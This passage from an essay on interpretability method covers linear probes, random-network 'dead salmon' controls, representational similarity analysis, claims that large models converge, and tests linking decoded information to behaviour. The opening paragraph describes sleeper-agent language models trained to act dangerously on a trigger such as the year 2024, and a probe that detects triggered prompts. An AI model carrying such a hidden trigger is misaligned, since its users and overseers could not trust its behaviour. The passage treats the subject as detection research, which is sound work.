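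Probes also have practical uses that require no claim about representation. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave dangerously when a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. The researchers took pairs of short exchanges in which the model answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the average difference between the activations for the two answers as a detector. It distinguished triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, although they had fitted it without any examples of the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. MacDiarmid and others suggest that the two kinds of prompt produced such different activations that many directions would have separated them. If so, such a detector is easy to build, but its success is weaker evidence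 that this particular direction represents danger.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels whose activity was significantly related to the task. The analysis had not corrected for the number of tests, and with enough voxels, some will pass a significance test by chance.

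*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on artificial networks has a similar weakness. It uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a method produces an explanation from a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. To detect such cases, it proposes running the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. If there are *B* copies, the *p*-value is

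*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible *p*-value is about 0.01. The paper applies this test to three kinds of linear probe.

In the first experiment, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 random ones on any layer, though its advantage over them rose in the later layers.

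The second experiment probed for parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks, and they did so by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing.

For the third, the researchers used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to repeat an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark in which linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Such results have encouraged the idea that language models contain a map of the world. This time the researchers kept the model's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that process them. The probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location before any processing, and about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was large and statistically clear. Training the later layers therefore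 does make location easier to decode, but much of the information about location was already in the word vectors.

The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading. The fish's brain contained no information about the photographs, so the significant voxels were false positives, whereas a random network does contain information about the film review. Its layers scramble the words without erasing them, so a linear probe can still detect traces of "terrible" or "wonderful", as Pimentel and colleagues predicted. The probe's success shows that the information is there, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to extract it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself makes this distinction for parts of speech, and warns against concluding that the layers that failed the test lack the information.

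The choice of random network depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the word vectors tests whether the later layers added anything to them. The paper also suggests partly trained copies, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. Rotation would be a good test of a claim about individual units but a poor one for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match and reach the same accuracy.

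Researchers can easily compare a trained network with copies that have random connections. Neuroscientists cannot build such a copy of a person's visual cortex, although the simulated V1 of Roth and colleagues served a similar purpose. The comparison brings the evidence closer to what Dretske and Shea require. On their theories, the states of a random network represent nothing, however well a probe does. If a probe does clearly better on the trained network than on its random copies, the trained network has at least acquired something through learning, but this doesn't show whether its later layers use it.

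### Are linear probes safe because they are simple?

Hewitt and Liang say that linear probes show "a significant capacity for memorization", although many researchers would defend these probes as too simple to learn a task themselves. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe got 71.2 per cent of the random tags right, with 45 tags to choose from. Its score fell to 64.0 per cent when it was forced to work through only ten intermediate dimensions.

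A linear probe is simple in form, but it can still overfit because it has one weight for each pairing of vector element and label. With vectors of 4,096 elements, a typical size for a language model, it can separate almost any 4,097 examples into two groups, however the researcher labels them. Testing on new sentences exposes this kind of overfitting, but it doesn't expose a probe that has memorised words, because most words in the new sentences also occurred in the training sentences. All three experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used linear probes, which succeeded on random networks despite their simplicity.

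Another defence of linear probes is that they resemble the network's next stage of processing. This was the fourth premise in the argument for the decoder's dictum, and it is weaker for a modern language model than for a single neuron. The next layer rescales the vector, combines it with vectors from other positions and passes it through a hidden layer with thousands of units. It could easily detect whether two elements have matching signs, which a linear probe cannot do. A linear probe may therefore miss information that the network uses, as well as find information that the network does not use.

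A better argument for linear probes relies on evidence about the network, not on the probe's simplicity. Harding notes evidence that networks often decode properties linearly even when their later layers are highly nonlinear, an idea known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. If a network decodes a given property this way, a linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for the network's own decoding.

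### Proxies and locators

Harding thinks that people debating which probe to choose have confused two uses of probes. A probe can be a *proxy* for the downstream system, which models how the later layers might decode the property. It can also be a *locator*, which helps researchers decide which part of the network to study.

Researchers need proxies because they cannot look up how the later layers read part of speech. They know every multiplication those layers perform, but the same multiplications handle many properties at once, and none produces a part-of-speech label that researchers could inspect. A probe is a guess about how the layers could read part of speech. Since one guess may be wrong, Harding considers the whole class of plausible proxies, and treats a state as carrying less information for the downstream system only if it carries less for every successful probe in that class.

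Using a probe only to locate information is easier. Experiments that alter activations are impractical to run on every part of a large network for every property, so researchers need a shortlist. An unrestricted probe is useless for this because it succeeds almost everywhere. A tightly restricted linear probe might succeed only in layers 8 to 14, which suggests looking there first. Researchers can use it this way even if they believe the network reads the property nonlinearly, because they are looking for where the information is easy to extract and assume nothing about how later layers extract it.

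A locator that points to the wrong layer wastes some time, but the next experiment will probably reveal the error, whereas a bad choice of proxies can corrupt that experiment. If researchers remove part-of-speech information from a layer until no linear probe can find it, and the model's predictions do not change, they may conclude that the model never used part of speech, even if its later layers were using a nonlinear code that the removal left intact.

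Harding provisionally limits the class of proxies to linear probes that do better than any smaller probe of the same type. Control tasks and description length can be seen as attempts to narrow the class further, on the assumption that the downstream system generalises rather than memorises. That assumption is questionable for language, for the reason Pimentel and colleagues gave. A language model has to store many facts about particular words, and some of its later layers may well handle each word individually.

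Harding regards the choice of class as an open problem, and the network's architecture does not solve it. The later layers together could compute almost anything a powerful probe could, so a class that included every readout they could perform would exclude very little. Considering only what the next layer could read would exclude too much, because a language model can carry information forward for many layers before any component responds to it. To choose well, researchers would need to know how the network reads the property they are studying, which is what they wanted the proxy to help them find out. They can still make progress by starting with a provisional class, such as linear probes, and revising it when changing the activations does not affect the network as those probes predict.

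## Comparing similarity structure

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems, such as a monkey's brain and an artificial network, respond to the same set of stimuli. It measures the distances between each system's responses to different stimuli, then compares the two sets of distances. RSA needs no labels or readouts, whereas a probe's results depend on the choice of both. Researchers often take a close match between the distances as evidence that the two systems represent the stimuli in the same way.

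### From responses to distances

Suppose researchers want to compare a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage in the visual recognition of objects, with one layer of a network that classifies images. They choose 50 pictures and record each system's response to each one. Each response is a list of numbers, perhaps the firing rates of 150 neurons in the monkey and the activations of 4,096 units in the network.

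They then calculate the distance between the monkey's responses to each pair of pictures. A common measure is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of responses. The distance is 0 if the lists rise and fall together perfectly and 1 if they are uncorrelated. Fifty pictures form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, each with its own distance. The researchers arrange these distances in a square table, called a *representational dissimilarity matrix*, with a row and a column for each picture. They make another table for the network.

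Finally, they correlate the monkey's 1,225 distances with the network's to get the RSA score. They don't need to match neurons to units, because the comparison uses only distances within each system. The same method can compare fMRI with single-neuron recordings, or a computer model with people's ratings of how similar things look.

In 2008, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used RSA to compare human IT, measured with fMRI, with monkey IT, recorded from single neurons. In both species, responses to animate and inanimate things differed more than, for example, responses to faces and bodies. A decoder could have shown that both brains distinguish animate from inanimate things, but RSA also showed which distinctions were large and which were small, and that this pattern was largely the same in both species.

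The choices that RSA does require can affect the result. *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* (Kieval, 2022) describes how the categories in the human data depended on the number of voxels. The researchers selected the voxels that responded most strongly to pictures. As they included more voxels, the categories became less distinct, and with 10,000 voxels the division between faces and bodies almost vanished. There are independent reasons to think this division is real, but in a less familiar area, selecting voxels this way could bias the result towards the structure the researchers expected.

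### Size and brightness

A matrix of distances does not record what the responses are about. For example, system A might respond to a picture with one number, the size of the object in it, and system B with the object's brightness. If a researcher tests both on pictures of a small dim object, a medium-sized object of medium brightness, and a large bright object, size and brightness each take the values 1, 2 and 3. The two matrices are then identical and the RSA score is 1, although A ignores brightness and B ignores size.

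| Brightness of the small, medium and large objects | Distances in A (small–medium, small–large, medium–large) | Distances in B (same pairs) | RSA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | −0.5 |

Making the largest object the dimmest leaves the match perfect, because distances have no direction. The match breaks only when the spacing changes, as it does when the medium-sized object is the brightest. With nine pictures, one for each combination of size and brightness, the score is about −0.22. (It falls slightly below zero because two different pictures that share a size must differ in brightness, and the other way round.)

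The original three pictures would also make a decoder's result misleading, since it could predict size from B's responses. But a confound has to meet a stricter condition to produce a high RSA score. It's enough for a decoder if brightness differs between small and large objects, but for RSA, pairs of objects that differ more in size must also differ more in brightness. We might hope that this is rare with photographs of many kinds of object.

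### Networks that look for one pixel

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested whether a high RSA score shows that two systems work by similar mechanisms. They call it a *mimic effect* when systems that respond to different features have similar distance matrices, and a *modulation effect* when the RSA score for the same two systems changes with the stimuli.

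One network was trained to classify ordinary photographs into ten categories. Others were trained on copies with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. These networks classified the altered photographs perfectly but performed near chance when the pixel was missing, so they had learned nothing useful about how dogs or ships look.

In one version, the researchers spaced the pixels to match the ordinary network's distances between categories. If that network responded similarly to cats and dogs, the pixels for cats and dogs were close together. On photographs with the added pixels, the RSA score between the ordinary network and this pixel network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. It was much lower when the pixel spacing was unrelated to the ordinary network's distances or reversed them. Without the pixels, all the scores were low.

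The researchers then replaced the ordinary network with recordings from macaque IT cortex. They added a small patch to each picture the monkeys had seen, positioning the patches so that the distances between them matched the distances between the monkeys' responses. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys as well as a network trained on natural images did. However, the monkeys had seen the pictures without patches. The researchers had also used the monkeys' response distances to place the patches, so an accidental confound is unlikely to fit as well.

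Their last experiment partly answers this objection. It used human IT responses to a popular set of pictures in six categories. The categories form a hierarchy, with faces and bodies grouped under humans or animals, and humans and animals grouped under animate things. This time the researchers placed the pixels according to the hierarchy, without using the brain data. Pixels for animate categories were close together, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting network matched human IT as well as a network trained on natural images did, while random placement produced a significantly lower score. Many features of real objects, such as colour and texture, probably follow the same hierarchy, since a cat resembles a dog more than an aeroplane in most ways. Any of these features could produce a similar match.

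Dujmović and colleagues do not claim to have found the confound behind any published result. They recommend using RSA to compare specific hypotheses. For example, a researcher can calculate the distances that would result if a brain area responded only to luminance, and see whether they fit the data better than distances based on shape. In the example of size and brightness, a researcher could easily separate the two hypotheses using the nine combined pictures. A match between a brain and a large network is much harder to interpret, because nobody has a full list of the features that either responds to.

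### Proxy vehicles and provisional representations

The philosopher Adina Roskies accepts that RSA leaves a lot open but defends it as evidence about representation. On her account, a pattern of voxel activity is a *proxy vehicle*. The real vehicle is presumably some population of neurons in the region, and the voxels show where to look for it. RSA also gives some information about content. If distances in IT follow the relationships among kinds of animal, that is a reason to think the neurons there represent kinds of animal.

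Responses to faces form a cluster in inferior temporal (IT) cortex but not in early visual cortex, and at a later stage the response to a given face stays the same when the head turns. Comparing these stages suggests that the brain works out whose face it is somewhere between them.

Roskies calls what RSA finds *provisional representations* because researchers have not yet identified the neurons involved or shown that later stages use the information. She points out that psychologists have accepted representations on evidence with similar gaps. In 1971, Shepard and Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional shape or mirror images. Their response times rose in proportion to the angle between the shapes, and psychologists inferred that people mentally rotate a representation of the shape. Nobody knew which neurons carried that representation, whereas RSA at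 least identifies a region of the brain.

The comparison works well for the vehicles of representation but less well for how they are used. A rotating mental image explains why a person takes longer on one trial than on another, but Roskies acknowledges that many RSA studies do not connect the distances they measure to anything the person does. She suggests relating them to behaviour, such as judgements of similarity.

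The mimic effect is a problem for her inference about content. She takes the match between monkeys and humans as some evidence that both represent object categories similarly. That is plausible on other grounds, because the two species are closely related and their visual systems have a common origin and work in similar ways. An artificial network and a brain have no common origin, so the same inference about them depends far more on the match itself.

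Roskies also explains how RSA might reveal misrepresentation. Part of IT seems to arrange animals by how predatory they are. Suppose a picture of a mouse produces activity there similar to the activity for lions, tigers and bears, while the mouse's position relative to other animals is normal in other areas. Roskies would say the person has misrepresented the mouse as dangerous. But lions, tigers and bears are also large, so one could equally say the person has misrepresented it as large. This is the problem of cross-cut categories that Gessell and colleagues raised for decoding, and measuring distances does not remove it.

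A defender of RSA could reply that content consists only of these distances. On this view, a form of *holism*, a state gets its content from its relations to the system's other states, not from its relation to things in the world. Two systems with the same distances then have the same content by definition. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued against holism long before most current work with RSA. Dujmović and colleagues add that holists should still worry about the modulation effect. Systems A and B would have the same contents when tested on the first three pictures and different contents when tested on others, though neither system has changed. A holist can answer that the distances among all possible stimuli are what matter. That is sensible, but a match on one sample of stimuli is then only weak evidence that the contents are the same, unless the researcher has reason to think the sample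 is representative.

### Do large models converge on one representation?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) draw a much bigger conclusion from matching distances. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato, who compared the things we perceive to shadows of a more fundamental reality. In their view, images and text are both shadows of one world, and larger models recover more of that world.

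The main evidence comes from comparing models trained only on images with models trained only on text, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, a vision model gives the ten other pictures nearest to it, and a language model gives the ten other captions nearest to its caption. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. Scores were higher for language models that predicted text better and for better vision models.

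The highest score was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

They also give a mathematical argument for convergence in an idealised world. The world consists of separate events, each with exactly one image and exactly one description. A model learns by distinguishing images that occur close together in time from images paired at random. With enough data, the best model of this kind gives images *a* and *b* vectors whose inner product, a measure of similarity, is

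⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a*|*b*) / *P*(*a*)] + constant

The logarithm is high when the two images occur together more often than chance would predict. Since every image has exactly one description, two descriptions occur together as often as their images do. A model trained in the same way on descriptions therefore ends up with the same similarities. But real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues discuss this limitation and found that more detailed captions led to better alignment.

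### Measuring convergence again

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can appear more alike just because they are larger. One cause is width, the number of elements in each vector. With many elements and few examples, chance correlations add up. If two unrelated models have vectors of *d*₁ and *d*₂ independent elements with a variance of 1, the expected sum of the squared covariances between their elements over *n* examples is

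*d*₁*d*₂ / (*n* − 1)

For vectors of 1,000 elements and 1,024 examples, this is about 978 instead of zero. It inflates measures that compare all the similarities at once, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a method related to RSA.

Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, any of which could match well by luck, and deeper models have more.

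To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to find a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score *s* is below τ. A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 would become about 0.17.

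Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with how good the language model was. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in alignment with model size. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation was still about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the *Aristotelian* hypothesis. The correction therefore removed much of the evidence for a shared global structure, but barely changed the result for nearest-neighbour overlap, the measure Huh and colleagues had mainly relied on. Gröger and colleagues say that their hypothesis refines the Platonic one and does not refute it.

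Researchers dispute how much the surviving overlap shows. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbours may be cars photographed from the same angle for a vision model, and captions about the same make of car for a language model. When they searched 15 million pairs, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models remained stable when the neighbourhood always contained one per cent of the collection. The two kinds of model seem to form similar broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

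Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend, because the best match that chance produces depends on the size of the models. In one family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend in corrected CKA kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

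Captions are another source of disagreement. Koepke and colleagues ranked language models by tests of reasoning and found that alignment levelled off for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that alignment keeps rising for newer models if the captions are informative enough, though alignment between vision and language remains far below alignment within either. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats a single caption as a noisy measurement. With single captions, a small sentence encoder of 22 million parameters aligned better than every language model with 7 billion parameters in the study. After correcting for noise, the study found that the encoder fell behind one family of language models on one of the two datasets. The modulation effect also applies to captions, since changing them can change which model seems closest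 to the supposed shared representation.

### What a perfect match would leave open

Landau and Keren object that a matching arrangement does not settle what either network represents. Better measurements could not answer this objection. Their target is the claim that models represent the structure of reality, not engineers who call any internal encoding a representation.

Suppose two networks both represent a photograph of a poorly lit horse as similar to photographs of dogs. Every measure of alignment counts this as agreement. Both networks may have mistaken the horse for a dog, or both may have correctly grouped it with other four-legged animals, but the distances between representations are the same in either case. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, and adding more networks that agree does not solve it.

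Huh and colleagues' idealised argument has the same difficulty. It shows that the model's similarities match how often events occur together. But in the idealised world each event has one image and one description, so the similarities match the co-occurrence of images and of descriptions equally well. Even if the argument applied perfectly to real models, it would not show that a language model represents events and not just sentences about them.

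A more modest version of the hypothesis, that models may converge on a shared statistical summary of their data, avoids this objection because it makes no claim about what the summary represents. Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis can be read this way. To support the stronger version, they say, researchers would have to identify the vehicles, find out how later processing uses them, and explain how they contribute to success or failure at particular tasks. They doubt that one can assess content at all without specifying a task.

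### Structure that a language model uses

Structural theories of content require that a system exploit a correspondence, so they suggest looking for further evidence that it does. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this requirement to models trained only on text. One of his examples is a study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared several such models' activations for colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

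Such a match gives the activations content only if it meets Shea's conditions. Williams therefore asks whether later processing is sensitive to the relations between the activations, and whether the match helps to explain the model's success.

Language models do contain an operation that responds to relations between vectors. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, points to attention, by which a model moves information from one word to another. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the vectors at two positions in a text, an attention head multiplies each by a learned matrix and takes the inner product of the results:

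score = (*W*_Q *h*₁) · (*W*_K *h*₂)

The higher the score relative to the scores for other words, the more information the head moves from the second position to the first, so the relation between the vectors affects what the model does next. Mallory contrasts this with a recurrent network, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a single vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of individual words. In both kinds of network, distances between activations may mirror something in the world, but Mallory counts this as *structural representation* only where a computation acts on those relations.

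This is a good reason to study attention, but it does not show that models use the distances that RSA measures. The matrices *W*_Q and *W*_K can discard some differences between vectors and magnify others, so two vectors that are far apart may receive a high attention score. Attention also compares words only within one text. In the colour study, the researchers gave the models a separate prompt for each colour and compared the activations afterwards, so the models themselves never compared "violet" with "olive". Their later layers may respond to each vector separately, as vervet monkeys respond to each alarm call.

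Williams finds more direct evidence in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who studied how language models name capital cities. Between two layers, a model added a particular vector to its activation for "Poland", and its output changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the activation for "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Where it worked, the model seemed to use a constant offset between countries and capitals, which is a relation between activations.

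The offset might still mirror either the relation between countries and their capitals or a pattern in how people use the names. Williams would choose the one that helps explain the model's success, and what counts as success depends on how the model was trained. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone had heard, people would still write "Warsaw". Answering "Warsaw" would then be a success for a model trained only to predict text, but a failure for one that human raters had further trained to give true answers.

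Researchers could find out which match a model uses by testing cases where geography and word use differ. For example, "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Researchers could adjust the activations to fit the true capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word statistics, and see which change improves performance more. Chen and colleagues did part of this for locations. They pushed two models' activations for city names away from the values that a probe associated with the correct latitude and longitude, and the models became much worse at naming the country. Pushing the activations towards those values helped only slightly. Williams notes that both models had been trained only to predict text, so factual accuracy was the wrong measure of success, and that Chen and colleagues did not test an alternative structure based on which place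 names occur together.

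## Linking decoded information to behaviour

A decoder can succeed, and two systems can have matching distances, even if the brain or network does not use the information. Researchers can get better evidence of use by comparing the decoded information with the subject's behaviour. If a person relies on activity in some brain area to decide whether a picture shows an animal, her decisions should vary with that activity. When the activity distinguishes animals from other things less clearly, she should be slower or make more mistakes. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* distinguishes potential information, which an experimenter can extract, from actual information, which the cortex receives. One test it discusses is whether the decoder's performance rises and falls with the participant's from trial to trial.

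### Correct and incorrect trials

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned people while they told shapes apart, and compared correct and incorrect trials. A classifier could read the shape's category from both retinotopic cortex, the early visual areas laid out as maps of the visual field, and lateral occipital cortex (LOC), a later area that responds to the shape of objects. Decoding from retinotopic cortex worked equally well on correct and incorrect trials, but decoding from LOC worked only on correct trials. Ritchie and colleagues take this to suggest that only the information in LOC might drive behaviour.

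The result in retinotopic cortex is also evidence that participants didn't simply look away on the trials they got wrong, since the early areas should then have lost the information too. But a lapse of attention could have weakened the response in LOC and separately caused the mistake, even if the decision never depended on LOC.

In *Linking the Brain with Behavior*, Robinson, Rich and Woolgar (2022) used a stricter test. They argue that on an error trial, the activity should change to a pattern that predicts the particular error. Their 22 participants saw a grey square in one of four positions and pressed one of four buttons, following one of two rules indicated by a coloured cue. The two positions on each side overlapped, so people often confused them. Each wrong button corresponded to a different kind of mistake. For example, if the square was on the far left and the first rule applied,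 the correct button was 4. Someone who used the wrong rule would press 3, someone who mistook the position would press 1, and someone who did both would press 2.

The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields from outside the head and can follow changes within milliseconds. They trained classifiers only on correct trials. When people mistook the position, the activity at first matched the true position, but later reversed to match the one they reported. When people used the wrong rule, the activity continued to match the true position.

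This partly answers the objection from Gessell and colleagues that people also make mistakes because they are tired or press the wrong button. A random slip would hit the position-error button only about a third of the time, and it would not explain the reversal. The late activity may still result from the decision rather than be its basis, since other parts of the brain could register a choice already made elsewhere. Robinson and colleagues favour the view that people used this late, internally generated pattern to decide.

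### Distance from the boundary

People make few mistakes in easy tasks, but every trial has a response time. To predict response times from brain activity, researchers use signal detection theory, a standard model of how people make decisions from noisy evidence.

Suppose a linear classifier reduces each pattern of activity to a position *x* on a line, with its boundary at zero. Responses to animate things form a bell curve around *d*′/2 and responses to inanimate things form one around −*d*′/2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The strength of the evidence that a picture shows something animate is then

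log [*p*(*x* | animate) / *p*(*x* | inanimate)] = *d*′*x*

so it grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. If *d*′ is 2, a pattern at 0.1 is only about 1.2 times as likely to come from an animate thing as from an inanimate one. A pattern at 1.5 is about 20 times as likely. People usually take longer when the evidence is weak, so they should respond faster to pictures whose patterns lie farther from the boundary.

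In *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, Ritchie and Carlson (2016) point out that a common kind of linear classifier makes the same assumptions as the observer in signal detection theory. If the observer gets her evidence from the recorded area, the classifier's boundary should approximate her decision boundary. The decoder's dictum takes for granted that a linear classifier can stand in for the brain's readout, but here that assumption leads to a testable prediction about response times.

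Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues (2014), in *Reaction time for object categorization is predicted by representational distance*, tested the prediction with existing fMRI recordings of human inferior temporal cortex, made while people viewed 92 pictures of faces, bodies, natural objects and artefacts. A different group of people judged as quickly as possible whether each picture showed something animate. They were faster for pictures whose activity patterns lay farther from the boundary between animate and inanimate.

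Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015), in *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, used MEG to find out when this relationship appears. They showed people 24 pictures, each with a small letter on top. In some blocks people categorised the picture, and in others they judged whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. Distances calculated from MEG responses during the letter task predicted how quickly people categorised the pictures, but not how quickly they judged the letters. The relevant differences between pictures therefore arise even when people aren't trying to categorise them.

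In the same study, the classifier still separated animate from inanimate things well between 160 and 180 milliseconds after a picture appeared, but a picture's distance from the classifier's boundary no longer predicted response time. The patterns for the animate pictures had moved closer together, so although they were still on the correct side of the boundary, their order by distance no longer matched the order of the response times. The study suggests that the brain may not be using the information at that moment, even though a classifier can.

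*Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson, 2018) tested where in the brain this relationship holds by training a separate classifier on the small cluster of voxels around each point. The study used two fMRI datasets, each from 15 people. In the first, the classifiers decoded animacy at 11,745 voxels, and distance from the classifier's boundary predicted response times for animate things at 6,410. In the second, the numbers were 8,824 and 2,015. The strongest correlations between distance and response time were about −0.38 and −0.34. In the second dataset, the classifiers also decoded animacy from prefrontal cortex, but the study found no evidence that distances there predicted response times.

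Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, found a larger effect while also controlling for shape. Their 32 pictures showed pets, insects, tools and vegetables, chosen so that whether a thing was elongated or rounded did not predict whether it was animate. In LOC, the average correlation between distance and response time (adjusted for accuracy) was −0.58 for animate things, so distance accounted for about a third of the variation. For inanimate things, the correlation was −0.12, which was not quite significant.

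Most of these studies found a clear effect only for animate things. One explanation is that people look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" by default when they find none. Grootswagers and colleagues tested this with faces and bodies, neither of which is defined as the absence of the other, and again found the effect for only one category, faces. They suggest that people may still have treated the task as "face or not". Often, then, only one side of a distinction predicts what people do, even when a classifier's accuracy seems to show that the brain draws a two-way distinction.

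### Similarity judgements and the animacy continuum

Response times test a boundary that the experimenter chose in advance, but similarity judgements can also test whether the experimenter chose the right categories. Sha and colleagues (2015), whose study Ritchie and colleagues describe, asked people to rate the similarity of many pictures of animate and inanimate things. They then compared the structure of these ratings with the structure of fMRI activity throughout the brain. Where the two matched, a single dimension best explained the activity, and it looked like a continuum of animacy rather than two separate classes.

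A classifier trained on the labels "animate" and "inanimate" could have succeeded whether the brain represents animacy as two categories or as a continuum. On a continuum, an insect might lie between a dog and a hammer, and people might be slow to call it animate for the same reason. This would help to explain why an object's distance from the classifier's boundary predicts response times. Grootswagers and colleagues cite evidence that this distance also correlates with how typical an object is of its category.

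The match with people's ratings makes it less likely that the dimension is an artifact of the recording, but it doesn't show what the dimension represents. Things that seem more animate may also look more like people or be more likely to move, and ratings of overall similarity could reflect any of these properties. To tell them apart, researchers would need pictures in which the properties vary independently, just as they needed large animals and small tools to separate animacy from size.

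### The proposed repair of the dictum

Ritchie and colleagues do not accept that activity represents something just because it predicts behaviour. They point out that V1 encodes simple features such as orientation, not the categories of objects. Yet Kok and colleagues found that people's expectations change activity in V1 in ways that predict how well they perform. In such cases, early processing affects later processing, which determines what the person does. An area may also hold information that correlates with behaviour but is in a format that later stages cannot read directly.

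They therefore propose a stronger requirement, that researchers start from a psychological model of how people make a judgement, such as signal detection theory or a model based on similarity, and use it to predict behaviour from the structure of the activity. They give the work on distance and the study by Sha and colleagues as examples. If the arrangement of the patterns predicts how long people take to make the judgement, they argue, it is implausible that the information is there but badly formatted, since the prediction relies on that format. They call this a promising way to establish representation, but do not say that the results so far are enough to do so.

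Requiring decoded information to predict behaviour excludes many accidental signals. A classifier might separate two sets of pictures because participants' gaze shifted slightly between them, but there is no reason to expect those shifts to order the pictures by how long people take to categorise them.

It does not exclude a state that merely correlates with the one the brain uses, as a change to Su and Zhang's example shows. In that example, a system's state contains two numbers, *M* and *Z*, and its decision depends only on whether *Z* is positive. Suppose both numbers follow a normal distribution around zero and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Suppose also that the response time falls in a straight line as *Z* gets farther from zero. A classifier that reads the sign of *M* will then match the decision in

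1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 80 per cent

of cases, and the distance of *M* from zero will have a correlation of about −0.60 with the response time. This is slightly stronger than the correlation that Ritchie and Op de Beeck measured in LOC, even though changing *M* would affect neither the decision nor its speed. If the scanner recorded *M* clearly and *Z* poorly, *M* could even be the better predictor.

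Something similar may happen in the brain. Distances in V4, an area midway through visual processing, also predict response times. Grootswagers and colleagues suggest that the brain may use V4 activity directly to make the decision, or that V4 may pass its structure on to later areas that guide the decision. Ritchie and Op de Beeck found a small correlation (−0.13) between distance and response time for animate things in early visual cortex, even though they could not decode animacy there. They suggest that the visual properties this area responds to make some things easier to categorise but are not enough to categorise them.

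Carlson and colleagues, like Grootswagers and colleagues, took the brain recordings from one group and the response times from another. The correlation must therefore come from differences between the pictures that affect most people similarly, and cannot come from moment-to-moment changes in a participant's brain that speed up or slow down her own responses. A large or colourful animal, for instance, might produce a more distinctive pattern in many areas and also be easy to recognise, whether or not the decision relies on all of those areas.

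Linking decoded information to behaviour better supports the claim that the brain could use the information than the claim that it does. Grootswagers and colleagues conclude that the information is "suitably formatted" for the brain to use, and they note that the method remains correlational. An unused copy of the right information is also suitably formatted, so it should pass a behavioural test for usable information. But Ritchie and colleagues require a representation to play a role in the system because of the information it carries, and an unused copy plays no such role. They are right that behaviour depends on how the brain decodes its own signals, but those may not be the signals the experimenter recorded.

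### Probes and a network's own answers

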